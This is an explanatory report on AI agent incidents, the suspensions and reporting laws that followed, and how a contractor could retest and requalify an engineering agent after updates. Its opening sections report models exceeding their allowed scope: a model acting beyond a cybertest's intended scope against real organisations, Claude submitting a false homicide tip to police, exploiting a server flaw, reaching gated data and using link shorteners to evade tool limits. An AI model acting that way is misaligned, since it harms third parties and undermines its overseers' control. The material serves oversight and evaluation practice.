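The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had reported a separate incident in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so fixing the configuration error in the other tests would not have prevented these actions.

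### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Incidents can also arise from tasks unrelated to hacking. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip claiming to remember someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

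According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, but the police would have received the same false information either way. This gap in the instructions is easy to fix, but there may be others. Giving the agent saved copies of web pages instead of live ones would prevent every kind of submission.

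Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, although its report gives the date as October 8. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip had gone unnoticed for 72 of the 81 days before Anthropic told the police, so faster reporting after discovery could have saved at most nine days.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic notified the agencies concerned, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

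Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task. An engineering agent could do the same if it lacked a password for a pump controller. Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the described cases in tests. Blocking known cases is necessary, but it is weak evidence that the tools would block cases nobody has found yet.

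### What the organisations suspended

An organisation has to decide how much to suspend before it knows the cause of an incident. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The second pause was broader, covering training and evaluation of its most capable models.

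| Organisation | What it suspended | How the suspension ended, or will end |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The main model in the Hugging Face break-in | No announced return |
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, from August | After two weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, from September 20 | On October 1; frontier training now has no live internet access |
| Anthropic | All cybersecurity evaluations, from July 23, and later some training | Reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous roles |
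| Anthropic | Live internet access for all internal evaluations, announced October 9 | When it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour |

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the security criteria for the reassigned teams. Such criteria are better than a fixed date, because a date can arrive before anyone has fixed the problem. But they have to be specific. "Reliably" could mean catching 90% of cases or 99.9%, so it would help if Anthropic published the figure it uses.

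The UK institute has also stopped allowing internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute was building controls to restrict when agents can go online, and monitoring that should block malicious activity as it happens.

A contractor can often suspend less of its agents' work because it has fewer unknowns. After the flood, it could stop agents from drafting pump programs but let them keep producing charts, provided the charts don't depend on the same folder of obsolete files.

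### What companies must report, and how soon

California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents". California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days from discovering the incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, and it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

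New York's shorter deadline lets officials warn others sooner, but the developer will know less when it reports. Anthropic, for example, published its July disclosure quickly, and within six weeks it had found another incident and withdrawn its explanation of the first three. In a good early report, the developer would therefore separate established facts from possible causes and promise an update.

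Neither deadline does much to speed up detection. If the Philadelphia tip had been a reportable incident, Anthropic's nine days would have met California's deadline and missed New York's, but California's 15-day limit starts at discovery, so the previous 72 days would not have counted. The tip almost certainly wasn't reportable. California's definition mainly covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

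Most everyday engineering incidents fall far below that threshold. The Replit deletion, the Amazon outage and the imagined flood injured nobody. The laws also place the duty on the company that developed the model, which may never learn that a contractor's agent wrote a faulty pump program. A US utility would usually have to report the sewage spill under its discharge permit, but it would not have to mention that an agent was involved.

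A confidential system like NASA's could fill part of this gap by collecting reports of near misses as well as accidents. If six contractors each reported that an agent had copied an obsolete program, the pattern would be visible before a second street flooded. Until such a system exists, the contractor can agree to similar terms with its customers and vendor. It might promise the utility a first notice within 24 hours and a full account after the reruns, and require the vendor to warn it within 24 hours when another customer finds a fault.

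## When must an agent be tested again?

After the flood, the contractor shouldn't let its agent draft pump programs again until new tests show that it keeps the frozen-reading check. But if the contractor retested only after incidents, its customers would often discover a problem first. Other events can also make earlier test results unreliable, and some happen unannounced.

### What should trigger a retest?

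| Trigger | How the contractor would find out | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A change to the configuration | Vendor notices, file comparisons, automatic checks on the model | The same tasks on the old and new versions |
| Worsening results | Reviewers reject more drafts or find more faults in random checks | A fixed set of tasks with known earlier results |
| An incident or near miss | Alarms and reports from staff or customers | The failed task and new variations on it |
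| Disuse | The date of the agent's last job | Tasks that expose harmful errors; the reviewers too |
| New equipment or engineering rules | Notices from the utility and standards bodies | New tasks for which the old answer is wrong |
| Elapsed time | The calendar | Fresh tasks from recent work |

An agent's results can worsen gradually, but one bad month may be chance. Suppose reviewers normally reject 6% of the agent's drafts and then reject 5 out of 40 in one month. An unchanged agent would have a month at least that bad about 9% of the time, or roughly once a year. If they reject 10 out of 80 over two months, the probability of a result at least that bad falls to 2%, which justifies a retest on the fixed set. If the agent does as well on that set as before, the requests have probably become harder or the reviewers stricter.

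Unlike a welder, an agent does not lose skill without practice. But while it sits idle for six months, the vendor may update its software, somebody may move the reference documents, and the reviewers may get out of practice. Before using the agent again, the contractor should compare its configuration with the recorded one, run the tasks that expose harmful errors, and give the reviewers some drafts with planted faults.

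A change at the stations can make an agent's work wrong even if the agent hasn't changed. Suppose the utility installs new level sensors that report zero when they fail, whereas the old ones froze at their last value. A program that looks only for frozen readings would treat a full well as empty and leave the pumps off. The agent would still pass the old frozen-sensor test, so the contractor has to rewrite the test before rerunning it.

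New editions of engineering codes, the published rules that designs must meet, cause a similar problem because a model may have learned the old edition from thousands of documents and keep applying it. The most informative test tasks are those where the two editions require different answers.

### How quickly do models turn over?

Android Bench, a public benchmark of how well models write Android software, shows how quickly models change. Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) dates the benchmark's first release to March 5, 2026. By July 8, the benchmark had added at least 13 models and archived 12. It added GPT-5.3-Codex on April 7 and archived it nine weeks later, on June 9.

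Archiving a model removes it from the benchmark's current list, and the vendor may go on selling it for much longer. But the contractor's trial, six weeks of parallel work, and probation could easily take more than nine weeks, so the contractor may finish qualifying a model after public comparisons have replaced it with newer ones.

### Can an agent change while its name stays the same?

Vendors can change how an agent behaves without renaming the model. Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of this. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the systems that ran its models in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026. These are five of the six:

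| Start | What changed | What users saw | Time to the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2025 | Some requests went to the wrong servers | Worse answers, for some users only | 30 days, plus 12 to finish installing it on Anthropic's own services |
| August 25, 2025 | A server setting was wrong | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; syntax errors in code | 8 days |
| March 4, 2026 | Claude Code reasoned less by default | It seemed less intelligent | 34 days |
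| March 26, 2026 | A bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | 15 days |
| April 16, 2026 | A new instruction limited the length of answers | Poorer code | 4 days |

Users began complaining in early August 2025, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation and opened an investigation only in late August. A routing fault initially sent 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. After a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers, that share reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so one customer could have had poor results for a week while another noticed nothing.

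Anthropic's own tests missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that corrects most of its errors can get noticeably worse before its test scores fall, so it is useful to record how many attempts each task takes as well as whether the agent passes.

In 2026, Anthropic announced the lower reasoning setting inside the product, so attentive users could have known about it. The deleted reasoning was harder to discover. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported users' complaints on April 14, nine days before Anthropic explained the causes.

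The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. The contractor's trial would also have missed it if the agent had worked through every task without a break. Engineers start a job, go to lunch and come back, so some retests should include a long pause.

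The three changes in 2026 affected Claude Code and related products but not Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. A contractor that ran its own agent software through the API would have avoided those changes, but not the faults of 2025.

Outsiders can cheaply detect some unannounced changes to a model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and some APIs report the highest of these. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities from one day to the next. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 a year for each service they tracked, and none were at OpenAI.

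Hourly checks of this kind would cost about $0.14 a year for one model, compared with $332 for a method that repeats 100 test questions. But no provider confirmed any of the changes, and the check can't distinguish a harmless change from a dangerous one. It also needs probabilities, which only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through a large gateway reported. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text output. Neither method would have caught the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, because the bug was in the software around the model. The contractor therefore needs to test the whole agent as well.

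### Comparing two versions of the pumping-station agent

Suppose the vendor releases a new model version. The contractor keeps a retest set of 200 tasks, with more difficult requests than ordinary work contains, and runs both versions on it. The old version passes 180 tasks, and none of its 20 failures is harmful. The new version passes 184. The totals suggest a small improvement, but the results for individual tasks show more:

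| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 168 | 12 |
| **Old version fails** | 16 | 4 |

A paired comparison matches the two versions' results task by task. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend a form of it that McNemar introduced in 1947. It uses only the tasks whose results differ, of which there are 28 here. If the versions were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 12 would then occur about 57% of the time, so the higher total is almost no evidence of improvement.

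The totals would also be 180 and 184 if the new version had gained four tasks and lost none. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so this result would be somewhat better evidence, and there would be no lost tasks to investigate.

Losses like these are common even when a new version is clearly better overall. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied five updates to small open models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming tasks, the old versions solved between 121 and 296 tasks, and each new version failed 17 to 40 of the tasks its predecessor had solved. A task in another set asked how many collisions occur when *n* cars drive in each direction along a road. One old version correctly answered *n* × *n*, but its successor answered *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2.

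Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers an update would make worse, using measures such as the new model's confidence. No measure worked best across all tasks and updates. The contractor can't yet use these measures instead of rerunning its tests, and they require access to the model's internal workings, which many vendors don't provide.

Some of the 12 losses may be due to chance. *AgentAssay* (2026) points out that an agent can fail or pass a single run by luck. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same small model twice on the same questions, 1.3% of the results changed. Agents that take dozens of steps probably vary more. The contractor should therefore run the old version twice, to see how many results change without an update, and then repeat each of the 12 lost tasks ten times on both versions.

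Suppose that eight of them now pass almost every time on either version. Three fail about half the time on the new version, but only for minor reasons such as missing comments. The last is to set a new start level at one station. The new version also removes the frozen-reading check in six runs out of ten, which the old version never does.

That one regression should outweigh the higher total. If requests of this kind make up 1% of 500 changes a year, the new version would produce three dangerous drafts a year. A reviewer who misses one in five would let one through about every 20 months. If the four extra passes carried over to live work, they would save the engineers about ten corrections a year.

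The contractor could reject the update or keep the old version for changes to start levels. It could also make the frozen-reading check read-only, as it already does with the cut-offs, and then repeat the comparison. The last option is probably best, since it would also protect the stations from the next version.

### How much should the contractor retest?

Running every test after every change would be wasteful, but the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. The instruction that Anthropic added in April 2026 was two sentences long. It told Claude to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools and, unless the task needed more, no more than 100 in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing found no decline, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The amount of retesting should depend on what the change could affect:

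| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| Something the agent can't see, such as how long the contractor keeps its logs | None; record the change |
| A reference document or the wording of an instruction | All tasks that expose harmful errors, plus those that use the document or instruction |
| A model version, reasoning setting, tool or permission | The full paired comparison, plus tests of conduct |
| A different vendor's model, a new make of controller or a new kind of task | A new trial, parallel work and probation |

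*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a similar core set of tests that runs automatically when the model, the instructions or the main reference documents change. The tests cover important everyday tasks and past failures. The agent's new answers may be worded differently from the old ones, but they must not break any rule that the old ones obeyed.

Each kind of risk also needs its own pass mark. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives an example that requires a pass rate above 95% for complex database code, perfect formatting for structured data, and no security violations. An update that misses any of these marks goes to a person for review, even if its average score has improved.

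Chishti and colleagues tried the approach on seven Claude models with 25 prompts. Database and login functions stayed stable, but tasks that required a strict data format varied more, and an average across the three categories could have hidden that variation. The trial was small and largely manual, and they admit that they set their pass marks by intuition.

The contractor can save money by leaving out tasks whose results never change. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and dropped those it always got right or always got wrong. This almost halved the benchmark but kept 86% to 89% of the questions whose results changed when they altered the model. The contractor could trim ordinary tasks in the same way, but it should keep the dangerous ones, however reliably the agent passes them, because failing those would do the most harm.

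### Approving changes in advance

Makers of AI-based medical devices face the same problem of frequent updates. A significant change to a device normally requires a new application to the FDA, the US regulator. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer can instead describe future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without applying again. The plan has three parts:

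- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each one, with pass marks it sets beforehand.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

FDA's August 2025 edition keeps these three parts.

One of the FDA's examples is software that warns hospital staff when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided it still detects nearly as many real emergencies. During retraining, the manufacturer finds that the software can also predict emergencies before they start. The manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan has no tests for prediction.

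The manufacturer must also keep to the testing method in its plan. In another example, a company improves software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan allows this change, but the company judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so it has to apply again. Without this rule, a company could change the standard whenever an update failed.

The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the latest version. Suppose the contractor accepts any update that passes at most two fewer tasks out of 200 than the version before it. After five acceptable updates, the agent could pass ten fewer tasks than the original. Comparing each update with the original as well would reveal the decline.

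The contractor could agree on a similar plan with the utility. The plan might allow new versions of the same model to make single-pump changes if the agent makes no harmful error in five runs of each dangerous task and passes no more than five fewer tasks than either the original or the latest version. If an update failed, the contractor would record the result and keep the old version. The plan would not cover permission to edit emergency cut-offs, however well the agent performed.

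The analogy is limited because a device manufacturer decides when to change its product, while an AI vendor can change a model without asking the contractor. An advance plan therefore works only if the contractor can keep using the old version while testing the new one.

### How often should it test when nothing seems to have changed?

For people, fixed intervals mainly guard against fading skill. For agents, they guard against changes that nobody noticed. If a silent change is equally likely on any day, it will go unnoticed for half the testing interval on average, even with a test that always catches it. At 500 drafts a year, the intervals compare like this:

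| Interval | Who uses it | Drafts before the next test, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Reactor operators, for the operating test | 250 |
| 6 months | Airline captains; some pipeline welders | 125 |
| 3 months | AIUC-1's technical tests | About 62 |
| 1 week | Practical for an agent | 5 |
| 1 day | Practical for an agent | 1 |

Agents can take tests far more often than people can, so the contractor should test them weekly on a set of about 20 tasks, and whenever it learns of a change. Once a year, it should also run a full trial with new tasks, because the old ones may no longer resemble the work.

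A weekly test will catch large increases in an agent's failure rate more reliably than small ones. If the rate rises from 1% to 10%, a test of 20 independent tasks has an 88% chance of producing at least one failure. If it rises only to 3%, the chance is 46%. An unchanged agent would also fail at least one task in about 18% of weeks, so a single minor failure should lead to more runs. A harmful failure should stop the agent until an engineer has investigated.

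### When can a suspended agent return to service?

Before it lets the agent draft pump programs again, the contractor could require the following evidence:

- Reruns identify the cause, or a barrier now makes the same error harmless.
- The corrected agent keeps the frozen-reading check in 59 different tasks that the people who fixed it haven't seen. This would support a failure rate below 5% on such tasks, compared with 14 failures in 40 before the fix.
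- A paired comparison shows that the fix hasn't damaged the agent's other work.
- Engineers have repaired every earlier program with the same fault.
- Someone who didn't work on the fix approves the return and records the reasons.

The agent should then go through another probation period, starting with a few low-risk stations.

If the investigation can't find the cause of the error, the agent may still return to tasks where that error could do no harm. For example, it could explain programs to engineers while people continue to write the changes.

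Temporary protections should stay in place until tests show that the system is safe without them. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes discarded the most likely next piece of text, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug, and answers got worse. The contractor should likewise keep the frozen-reading check read-only after removing the obsolete program from the agent's folder.

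The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have a plan for going back to an earlier version. The contractor needs to choose an earlier version of its agent before an incident and confirm that it still works with the current tools and documents, because an agent that passed in March may fail in November if the simulator has changed.

### Is it cheaper to stay on the old version?

Chishti and colleagues list the cost of repeated testing as an open problem. In a hypothetical budget, running 200 tasks three times at $3 a run costs $1,800 and 40 hours of engineers' time at $120 an hour costs $4,800, so each retest costs $6,600. Testing six new versions a year would cost $39,600, compared with $13,200 for two.

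The new version in the pumping-station example might avoid ten corrections a year. If each correction takes an hour, the time saved is worth $1,200, far less than the retest costs, so the contractor could reasonably skip that release. A version that could handle linked pumps might save hundreds of hours. A version that resisted hidden instructions much better could be worth testing even if it saved no time.

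The contractor can stay on an old version only while the vendor offers it. If the vendor gives 60 days' notice of retirement and requalification takes 90, the contractor will have no qualified agent for 30 days, and its engineers will have to write about 40 changes themselves. They could do that, but a manager under pressure might instead approve the new version before requalification is finished. The contractor should ask for a longer notice period in its contract and start testing replacements before any notice arrives, perhaps once or twice a year.

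The contractor could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A model rented from a hosting company may still change, since 34 of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found affected open-weight models. Running the model on its own computers would let the contractor control when the model changes.

Even then, changing the hardware or supporting software can alter some results. When Kübler and colleagues did this with one model, between 2.4% and 2.8% of its results differed, although overall accuracy did not measurably decline. The contractor would also have to maintain the computers and might have to accept a weaker model. For 500 changes a year, paying for two retests is probably better value.
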